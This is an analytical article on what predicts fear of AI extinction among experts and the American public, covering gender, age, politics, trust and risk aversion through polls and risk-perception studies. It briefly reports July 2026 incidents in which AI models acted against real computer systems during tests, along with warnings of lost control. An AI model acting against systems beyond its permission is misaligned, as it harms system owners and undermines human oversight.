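The authorities in charge of nuclear power have usually told the public that the risk is small, so people who trust them believe this reassurance and also expect them to prevent accidents. With AI, some of the most prominent scientists warn of extinction. People who trust those scientists should give higher estimates, while people who trust companies to act responsibly should give lower ones. Because scientists disagree, the effect of trusting science also depends on which scientists a person has in mind.

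People who trust what AI companies' leaders and staff say about the risk may become more worried, while those who trust the companies to handle it may become less worried. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that described AI as an extinction risk. In 2026, IST notes, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it.

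Opposite effects like these can hide each other. Suppose each step up a trust scale raises the estimate by 2 percentage points for scientists and lowers it by 2 points for companies. People who trust one institution often trust others too, so suppose the correlation between the two kinds of trust is 0.6 and both vary equally. A survey that asked only about scientists would then find an effect of

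2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 points per step,

less than half the true one. If the survey asked only about trust in institutions in general, and respondents averaged their views of scientists and companies, the two effects would cancel out completely. The survey would find no correlation, even though both kinds of trust affected the estimates.

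## How do the same traits relate to fear of AI in the general public?

Polls of the public have larger and more politically varied samples than most surveys of experts. In the United States, politics now has the clearest link with fear of AI. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed in 2023, but liberals are now much more likely to worry that AI could end humanity. Differences by gender and age are small.

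All of these groups are fairly worried. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US polls from 2026, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In one of them, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

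### What "concerned" means in a poll

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the most quoted recent figure on extinction. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of US adults said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

That figure is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Like experts' ratings of worry, it depends on both how likely people think the outcome is and how terrible it would be, and the question's wording, "could potentially", refers only to a possibility. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die. Some of the 14% who were "not so concerned" probably believe there is a small risk, though Roser takes the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is one.

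Other questions about AI and extinction give very different totals:

- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September. In it 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity.
- The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction.
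- Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of the British public would name AI without prompting, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

The dates and countries differ, but most of the drop from 73% to 9% probably comes from the questions.

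Words such as "likely" or "almost certain" don't translate into probabilities. In the Politico poll, 17% chose "almost certain". If they all meant at least 90%, Americans' mean estimate would be at least 15%, even if everyone else's estimate was zero. But some people may choose "almost certain" to express alarm. An earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities asked for a number. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was around 15%.

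Poll results can also change a lot when people's probability estimates barely change. Suppose people call themselves concerned once their estimate passes 3%. If 19 in every 100 people go from 2% to 4%, the concerned share rises by 19 percentage points, but the average estimate rises by only 0.38 points. If everyone who was already concerned instead went from 10% to 30%, the concerned share would stay the same.

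Many people also have no firm view. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of the public choose "not sure" on some of Pew's AI questions. Only 2% gave no answer to Quinnipiac's question about human survival, so its totals probably include many people who had hardly thought about the issue.

### Women are slightly more worried in general

In its October 2025 study of the US public, Clearer Thinking found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in people's overall concern about AI. Women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned. The other traits had at most a negligible effect.

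The gender pattern may be different for extinction. In the British survey, men were if anything more likely than women to name AI as a cause of extinction, after adjustment for age, ethnicity, education, region and vote, but Rethink Priorities notes that the true difference could easily be zero. Only around 130 people named AI, too few to detect a small gap. Gender differences were clearer for other threats, with men more likely to name nuclear weapons and women more likely to name climate change. The Express Tribune reports that both men and women in the Politico poll were concerned about AI.

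The public pattern slightly resembles the one among experts, where women were less positive than men about AI in general but expected fewer extreme outcomes. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the two parts of the public pattern come from different countries and different questions.

Women's lower use of AI probably doesn't explain their greater worry. In June 2025, YouGov found that 31% of American men and 20% of women had used AI to draft or proofread text, and that 19% of men and 7% of women had used it for coding. But in 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If that is still true, using AI less should make women less worried. However, the frequent users of 2023 were early adopters, who may have been unusually young or have read more about the risks.

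### Young adults are at least as worried as their elders

Under-30s used to be less worried about AI than older adults. In June 2026, 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, about the same share as among people in their 30s and 40s and people aged 65 and over. This was the first time Pew Research Center had recorded a majority in the under-30 group.

A Gallup and Bentley University poll of 3,270 adults, conducted on 4–11 May 2026, suggests that young adults may even be more negative about AI than adults overall. Semafor reports that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. The share among all adults had been 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that opinions of AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it had worsened most among the young.

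These results contradict the idea that fear of AI is mainly older people's dislike of new things. They also show that events influence this fear, because it changed too quickly among the young for ageing to explain.

Neither poll asked about extinction, and young people looking for a first job have more immediate reasons to dislike AI. There is little evidence on how age relates to fear of extinction. The Express Tribune reports that concern in the Politico poll was spread across age groups. In the British survey, older people were less likely to name climate change, but Rethink Priorities describes no similar link for AI.

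Pew and Gallup are good sources on age because they recruit their panels at random. Many online polls rely on volunteers, and their results for young people can be badly wrong. Roser cites a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

### Liberals have become more worried and conservatives have not

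In 2023, 42% of US liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported 61% and 44%. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals, while the one-point fall among conservatives is too small to be meaningful.

The rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about nine points. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so the levels could be off, but a constant bias would not produce a trend.

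In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. This is about as close as a question about concern can get to a catastrophe estimate.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (November 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which seems to contradict the new finding. Both results can be right, for several reasons.

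The Pew Research Center and YouGov polls differ mainly in timing. Pew questioned its 5,023 respondents on 9–15 June 2025, over a year before YouGov's new figures came out. The next table shows the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in three Pew polls. The Republican figure for 2023 follows from the nine-point fall that Pew Research Center (2025) reported, and the party figures for 2026 come from Roser.

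| | 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |

The share of Republicans worried about AI was 13 points higher than the share of Democrats in 2023, but seven points lower by 2026. The parties were equal in 2025 only because their trends were crossing. Clearer Thinking's finding that politics did not predict concern dates from October 2025, a few months after that crossing. The share of all adults who were worried hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, so the national figure does not show the reversal. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the big national increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

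The two questions also measure different things. A Republican who dislikes chatbots in schools and a Democrat who fears for her job may both be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life without thinking about extinction. Someone who fears extinction but is excited about medical advances might tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited.

Finally, YouGov compared liberals with conservatives, while Pew compared Democrats with Republicans. Both parties include moderates, which narrows the gap between them. Suppose 61% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 44% of conservatives are concerned. If Democrats are half liberal and half moderate, and Republicans are three-quarters conservative and one-quarter moderate, then 55.5% of Democrats and 45.5% of Republicans are concerned. That is a 10-point gap between the parties, compared with 17 points between liberals and conservatives.

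Democrats were more worried in several other polls from 2026. YouGov asked 2,177 people between 18 February and 1 March whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In another poll, covered in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), people said how serious the risks from AI were.

| Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
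|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February–1 March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| 22–28 June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| 18–21 September | The risks from AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The questions differ too much for the table to show whether the gap grew during the year.

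*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the 17% in the Politico poll who thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity included equal shares of Harris and Trump voters. The ten-point gap between the two groups of voters must therefore come from those who saw a moderate or significant risk.

The parties also agree on some policy questions. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), including majorities in both parties (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Politico poll showed less agreement about a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported.

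### Did the September warnings cause the change?

YouGov's new figures came out in a month of unusually stark warnings. Chivers (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, that leading AI scientists had backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction. Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The researcher who gave the warning had quit, accusing Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top US AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

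The warnings cannot have created the political gap, because Democrats were already more worried in February and June, but they may have widened it. The Politico poll began on 13 September, so its respondents could have heard most of the warnings, but their effect can't be measured without an earlier poll that used the same question. YouGov's trend compares 2023 with September 2026, so other developments in those three years could also explain the change, including the security incidents of July 2026, when AI models acted against real computer systems during tests.

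Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The incidents and warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI's everyday effects. They may still have made people more afraid of extinction, which few would consider when asked about their day-to-day lives.

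Any explanation based on alarming news also has to account for conservatives, who heard the same news and did not become more worried. People may be following their party's leaders. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and made AI development a priority, which may reassure his supporters and make his opponents more suspicious of AI. The polls don't test this explanation, but it would also fit the fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to Trump.

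The membership of each political group may also have changed. Someone who called himself a moderate in 2023 may call himself a liberal now, and researchers who poll different people each time can't tell whether people changed their views or just their political label. They could tell by interviewing the same people repeatedly.

Conservatives are not always less worried about AI. In the 2024 British survey, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. Rethink Priorities treats this result with caution because Reform voters seldom named climate change, which left more of them with room for AI among their three choices. More recently, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry grew after the September warnings.

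### People who like technology can still fear AI

The available polls contain only rough substitutes for a measure of technology optimism. One is experience working in the technology industry, since people who have it are probably more comfortable with technology than most. In the YouGov survey from February and March, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

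*Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a July report from the University of Wisconsin, shows how often hope and fear go together. It asked Americans about the use of AI in science and technology:

| Statement | At least somewhat agreed |
|---|---|
| It will make life better for the average person | 45.4% |
| It will make life worse for the average person | 34.9% |
| It will have valuable unintended outcomes | 51.7% |
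| It will have harmful unintended outcomes | 69.5% |
| It will let humanity go beyond its current limits | 65.9% |
| It will cross boundaries that it should not cross | 59.4% |

If the same people rated every statement, at least 35% must have agreed both that AI will let humanity go beyond its limits and that it will have harmful unintended outcomes, because the shares who agreed with each statement add up to 135.4%. By the same reasoning, at least 15% must have expected both a better life for the average person and harmful unintended outcomes. That minimum is a third of everyone who expected a better life.

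Optimism about AI seems to go with less demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, and its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought so, according to ScienceBlog. But people could want more regulation without fearing catastrophe, since most of AI's current problems could also justify it.

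CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found the same mixture. Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, but most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Comparisons between countries suggest that familiarity with AI does not remove fear either. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. The daily users themselves may not be more fearful, since people in rich countries may worry more because of news coverage or job markets. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, and pessimism about jobs and inequality. Much of the fear in international polls may therefore be economic.

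### Low trust and high concern may not go together

Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, close to the 73% who were concerned about human survival. We can't tell from these totals alone whether distrustful people are more afraid, because anywhere between 47% and 73% of the population could be in both groups. If trust and concern were unrelated, the overlap would be 54%.

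Trust in companies is low on other measures too. In the Gallup and Bentley poll, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Opinions about government regulation of AI depend heavily on the wording. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults on 24–30 March 2025, 44% trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust. In August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the US *government* to do so. Some people may have changed their minds in between, but many Americans also think better of "the United States" than of their government.

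Comparing political parties gives weak evidence that trust in regulation does not strongly reduce concern about AI. In Pew's November 2025 analysis, Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life, although they differed widely in how much they trusted the country to regulate AI. If trust strongly reduced concern, the more trusting party should have been less concerned. The evidence is weak because the answers on trust and concern come from separate surveys, and other differences between the parties could have hidden the effect.

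People may be more afraid of AI if they trust those who warn about it. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

### Do experts and the public show the same patterns?

The public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the Annenberg survey, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade. Among LEAP panel experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect over the next 20 years. This 40-point gap is wider than any political gap in the American polls, though part of it may come from the different time spans.

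*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) also found large differences of opinion between AI practitioners and the public. Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. The two groups differed significantly on every statement they rated, and practitioners were more favourable to AI in several ways. For example, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public supported letting companies train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Only 32% of practitioners strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 74% of the public. Loakman and Lin compare their results with Pew's earlier survey, in which they see optimistic practitioners and a pessimistic public.

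The practitioners and the public in this study were of similar ages and came from similar regions, so neither age nor region is likely to explain the differences. The data were too skewed for a breakdown by either trait. Loakman and Lin found participants through university mailing lists, industry contacts and social media, and removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, so the remaining practitioners may be more enthusiastic than the profession as a whole.

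Although the public is more worried about AI than experts are, its median estimate on LEAP's question about a smaller AI disaster by 2050 was well below the experts'.

The table compares how each trait relates to concern about AI among experts and the public. Most of the evidence is about worry or general outlook, because few catastrophe estimates are broken down by these traits.

| Trait | Experts | US public | Comparison |
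|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women less positive about AI, but expect fewer extreme outcomes | Women slightly more concerned overall | Same direction for general worry |
| Age | Little difference; those aged 45 and over are less often mainly concerned | Little difference in one poll; young adults more negative in another | Same direction, but weak |
| Politics | Conservatives saw slightly less risk to society in 2022 | Republicans more concerned in 2023, Democrats in 2026 | Opposite direction in 2022–23, same direction if experts have not changed |
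| Technology optimism | Not compared with catastrophe estimates | Only rough substitutes; hope and fear often go together | No expert data |
| Institutional trust | Not compared with catastrophe estimates | Low trust and high concern, but the overlap is unknown | No expert data |

The row on politics shows that the public's answers can be a poor guide to what experts think. In 2023, the relationship between politics and views on AI among the public was the opposite of the one among AI scientists in 2022. The public's relationship has since reversed and now matches the scientists' 2022 result, but nobody has repeated the survey of scientists.

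## Why would gender and politics go with judgments of risk?

Risk researchers have long known that men and women, and liberals and conservatives, often disagree about hazards such as nuclear waste and pesticides. Their main explanations are differences in power, cultural identity, aversion to gambles and exposure to harm. None of the key studies collected estimates of the probability of human extinction, so applying their findings to AI experts is an inference.

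### White men rate hazards lower than everyone else

Between November 1992 and January 1993, interviewers telephoned 1,512 Americans and asked them to rate the health risks of 25 hazards, such as street drugs, nuclear power plants and air travel. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) scored the answers from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk) and averaged them. The average was 2.8 for white men, 3.1 for both white women and non-white men, and 3.3 for non-white women.

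White men gave all 25 hazards a lower average rating than white women did, though the gap was modest. Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress, but the sample had just 214 non-white people. This pattern became known as the white male effect. Flynn and colleagues took it as evidence against biological explanations, such as the idea that women worry more because they give birth. Those explanations should apply to every race. They suggested that white men may worry less because they run many of the risky activities and gain the most from them.

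Much of the gap between white men and everyone else came from a subgroup of white men with low scores. Flynn and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring white men one by one until the rest had the same average as everyone else, which meant removing 246 of the 616, or 40%. Only 15% of white women and 16% of non-white men scored as low as the men who were removed. This comparison is more informative than the removal itself, because removing enough low scorers would bring any low-scoring group level with the others, so that step alone doesn't show that these men are a distinct type.

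The 246 men were no older or younger than the other respondents, but they differed in several other ways:

| | Low-risk white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Had a college degree | 43% | 26% |
| Politically conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Trusted government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
| Trusted the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |

Later surveys found the effect again, including one in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi (*Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*). But Finucane, Slovic and colleagues concluded from a new national survey that the distinction between white men and others was "more complex than originally thought" (*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, 2000). They found, for example, that Asian men saw certain risks much as white men did.

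In the AI Impacts survey, women expected fewer extremely bad outcomes than men, as well as fewer extremely good ones, which is evidence against the idea that women simply rate every hazard higher. The men who rate risks low are also a poor model for AI researchers, who tend to be highly educated but mostly lean left. The role of race is unknown, because none of the expert surveys described earlier published catastrophe estimates by race.

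### Discounting dangers that threaten a way of life

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argued in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that culture explains the white male effect. In their view, people tend to dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten an activity that gives them status. A man who earns respect by running a factory, for example, has a reason to doubt that factories are harmful. This is the central idea of cultural cognition, the theory that people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group.

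The theory places people on two scales. Hierarchical people accept that rank, sex or age should determine who does what, while egalitarians don't. Individualists expect people to look after themselves, while communitarians expect society to look after them. The team measured both in a 2004 telephone survey of 1,844 Americans, who also rated environmental risks and the health risk of abortion. The averages below come from *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), an early draft that the team substantially revised before publication. Higher scores mean more concern.

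| Worldview | Environment: white men | Environment: white women | Abortion: white men | Abortion: white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 2.55 | 2.88 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.03 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 3.23 | 3.35 | 2.32 | 2.23 |

The key result is that both men and women worried less about the environment the more hierarchical they were, but men's concern fell more steeply. The gender gap was therefore widest among hierarchical people and smallest among egalitarian communitarians, where it was not statistically significant.

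The abortion results are the best evidence against general fearlessness as the cause. Hierarchical people worried less than egalitarians about the environment but more about abortion. Among white respondents, hierarchical women worried most about abortion. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that abortion rights challenge the status these women gain from motherhood.

Kahan later wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project that hierarchical, individualistic white men, less than a sixth of the population, account for the whole effect. The draft supports a weaker claim. When the team accounted for hierarchical white men separately, the remaining gender difference in environmental concern was no longer significant. But that regression compared women of every worldview with a group of men who were nearly all egalitarian. Among egalitarian individualists, white women still scored 0.18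 points higher than white men, a gap more than half as large as the one among hierarchical individualists.

Cultural cognition theory predicts a small gender gap among AI researchers, because most of them are left of centre and egalitarians tend to be on the left. But Pew Research Center found a large gap in experts' general outlook on AI, so cultural cognition is unlikely to be the main reason why women in AI are less positive about it than men. Pew didn't measure worldviews, though, and the women in its sample may have been more egalitarian than the men.

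### Whose way of life does AI threaten?

Cultural cognition fits the political evidence on experts better. Strict AI rules would restrict private companies, so people who value free markets have a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. In Bao's 2022 survey, conservative AI scientists did see slightly less risk to society than liberal ones.

But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found the opposite. More conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that diagnoses illness. On average, people who were one standard deviation more conservative rated the risk 0.22 standard deviations higher for cars and 0.14 higher for diagnosis. The link for AI in general was weaker (0.08) and could be due to chance.

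Both results could fit the theory. Conservatives could defend AI because it is a product of private enterprise, or fear it because it disrupts traditional work and hands human decisions to machines. The theory can also explain YouGov's finding that fear of extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives, if AI has become associated with President Trump and large technology companies. Because the theory can explain either result afterwards, it has not predicted much. To test it fairly, researchers would have to state in advance which aspect of AI each group will find threatening, as Kahan and colleagues did for abortion.

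The same logic applies to professional identity. AI researchers' status depends on building AI, so some probably resist the idea that it could kill everyone, whatever their gender or politics. But about a quarter of the AI authors in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at roughly one in five or higher, so any such resistance has clear limits. Warning of extinction can also bring status, especially in AI safety, where a low estimate might make a person's work seem less important.

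### Aversion to gambles and exposure to job losses

In a January 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues examined why women are more sceptical of AI than men. They surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada, all from a YouGov panel of volunteers. The data date from November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers works.

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* gives averages of 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men, a difference of 11%. That is about the size of the gender gap in attitudes to trade. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so even women leaned very slightly towards disagreeing on average.

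The researchers tested two explanations for the gap. The first was risk aversion, which they measured by offering a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain money suggests risk aversion. Women chose it more often than men did. A clear gender gap in perceived AI risk appeared only among people who chose the certain money. Among those who preferred the gamble, men and women saw similar risk.

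The second explanation was exposure, meaning how likely a person is to lose out from AI. The researchers measured this roughly, mainly by education, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. People without a degree saw more risk in AI, and among them, women were more exposed than men because of the jobs they tend to hold. But women also saw more risk than men with the same level of education, so exposure measured this way explains only part of the gap.

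Women may also not be more exposed to AI at work overall. The OECD finds that women and men face roughly the same exposure. Women are overrepresented in clerical jobs, which are highly exposed, but underrepresented in the most exposed jobs, such as those in science and engineering. Women also don't always worry more about their jobs. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 people, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing them, while women were slightly more afraid of a machine revolt. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

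The PNAS Nexus researchers also ran an experiment in which they told respondents about a company considering generative AI and varied the stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the chance was 100%, men and women supported the plan about equally. At 30%, average support was 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men. According to *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, women also became more supportive of government regulation as the outlook for jobs worsened, while men's views on regulation barely changed.

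Magistro told Northeastern Global News, in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), that the gender gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment doesn't quite show that. Lowering the chance of a net gain in jobs from 100% to 30% makes the outcome less certain, but it also makes job losses likely, so women may have been reacting to the losses rather than to the uncertainty. If uncertainty alone mattered, the gap should be widest at 50%, where a yes-or-no outcome is least certain, and slightly narrower at 30%. A cleaner experiment would keep the expected number of jobs the same and vary only how far the result could differ from it.

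There is also a question about how well a single gamble measures risk aversion. Petrova (2026), in *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing*, describes a large study of children in which the difference between boys and girls vanished once the researchers allowed for mistakes and guesses. To see how guessing could create a gap, suppose 30% of boys and 30% of girls would choose a gamble if they thought about it, but 40% of boys and 10% of girls pick at random. Random choosers take the gamble half the time, so the shares who appear to like risk are

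boys: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%

girls: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%.

The children's study doesn't show that this happened in the PNAS Nexus survey, whose respondents were adults. Several gambles with different payoffs would make guessing easier to detect.

### Risk aversion is not a probability

Even if women are more averse to risk, they need not give higher catastrophe estimates. Risk aversion is a preference about which gambles to accept, while a catastrophe estimate is a belief about how likely an outcome is. Suppose two researchers both see a 98% chance that AI goes well and a 2% chance of catastrophe. One considers a catastrophe 10 times as bad as success is good, and the other considers it 100 times as bad. Their overall verdicts are

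0.98 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.78

0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

Two people who agree exactly about the danger of AI could still disagree about whether to welcome it, if one is more averse to risk. Risk aversion could help explain why women in AI are less enthusiastic about it than men but no more likely to expect extinction. It doesn't explain why women would put less probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

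Exposure to job loss is a weaker explanation for experts' views. Women and men in Pew's expert sample were about equally worried about job losses but differed greatly in their overall view of AI. Extinction would also affect everyone, so differences in job risk give men and women no direct reason to estimate its likelihood differently.

### Do gender gaps disappear among scientists?

If women worried more than men only because they had less scientific training, the gap should disappear among scientists. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997) tested this in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* with a mail survey that asked about nuclear technology. The survey used a large random sample of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, drawn from the association's biological and physical science sections.

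Men saw substantially less risk than women. Neither the level of scientific training nor attitudes towards nature and technology explained the difference. Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists, and this effect added to that of gender.

Women in Pew's expert survey may have been less positive about AI partly because more of them study fairness or ethics. But among the scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, gender was still related to judgments of risk after accounting for field, and the same could be true in AI. Because few biologists are experts on reactors, the study shows that general scientific training doesn't remove the gender gap, but not whether specialist knowledge of a hazard would.

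Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to close the gap among the public either. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that American men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, but women are still more sceptical about how AI will affect their lives. Men do use chatbots more often, so the two groups don't have equal experience with them. The figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults (*Pew finds women more skeptical of AI despite similar chatbot use*, 2026).

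### More knowledge can go with wider political gaps

On some subjects, left and right disagree most among the best-informed people. In 2012, Kahan and another team tested about 1,500 Americans on science and numeracy and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. Egalitarian communitarians saw a high risk and hierarchical individualists saw a low one, and the gap was wider among people with better scores. According to Temple University's Law & Public Policy Blog, the team's explanation is that people with stronger skills in science and numeracy are better at using evidence that supports their group's beliefs and discarding the rest.

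Kahan reported a similar result in *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection*. The people most inclined to question their first intuition were also the most likely to reason in a way that favoured their political side.

In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a large national survey to check whether the pattern applied to other topics. Political differences over climate change and stem cell research were wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which suggests that knowledge goes with wider gaps mainly on subjects that already divide people along political or religious lines.

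Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand dispute Kahan's explanation, arguing that many of these studies confuse political loyalty with prior beliefs. Two honest people who trust different sources can also move apart as they learn more. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both start at 50% on whether a technology is dangerous. The liberal thinks scientists are four times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real, while the conservative thinks they would issue one either way. After one warning the liberal is at 80%, and after a second, independent warning at 94%, while the conservative stays at 50%. The gap grows with each warning, though neither has twisted the evidence to suit a group.

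Attempts to repeat the experimental results have also had mixed success. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. This seriously challenges the claim that skill makes people more biased. But it doesn't overturn the survey finding that political gaps over climate change are wider among better-informed people, which could have other causes, such as different sources of news.

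How closely politics goes with judgments of AI risk depends largely on how political AI has become. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still described AI as "not a polarized issue" among US adults, though it found that trust in scientists differed by party. Two months later, YouGov reported a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on fear of extinction. If AI is becoming less like nanotechnology and more like climate change politically, well-informed people could soon be more divided over it than the rest of the public. Repeating Bao's survey would show whether AI scientists are already more divided.

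But professional expertise may work differently from general knowledge. In 2016, Kahan and colleagues gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public legal problems that touched on politics. Judges with opposing worldviews mostly agreed on the law, while the public divided along cultural lines. But the same judges disagreed about risks to society, such as climate change, much as the public did. Their training seems to have limited the influence of their worldviews only on the kinds of questions they were trained to answer.

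An AI researcher's training covers how models learn and fail. A catastrophe estimate also depends on how companies, governments and armies will behave over several decades, which few AI researchers have studied. Politics could therefore affect their estimates of extinction even if it has little effect on their technical forecasts. No survey has tested this, but researchers could test it by asking the same experts a technical question, such as when AI will reach a certain ability, and a political one, such as whether governments would contain a dangerous system.

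### Why women in AI might expect fewer extreme outcomes

None of these explanations predicts that women will put less probability on both the best and the worst outcomes. One possible reason is confidence, since a less confident person might avoid giving high probabilities to extreme outcomes. InternetUA's *Упевненість не допомагає. Чоловіки частіше переоцінюють свої знання про ШІ* (2026) describes a Harvard survey of more than 5,000 American adults in which men were more likely than women to say they knew the answer to questions about AI when they didn't, although both sexes gave wrong answers about equally often.

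Confidence could explain the pattern only if cautious people favour the middle of the scale instead of spreading their probability evenly over all five outcomes. The Harvard results are also about the general public, and women who publish at leading AI conferences may be no less confident than their male colleagues.

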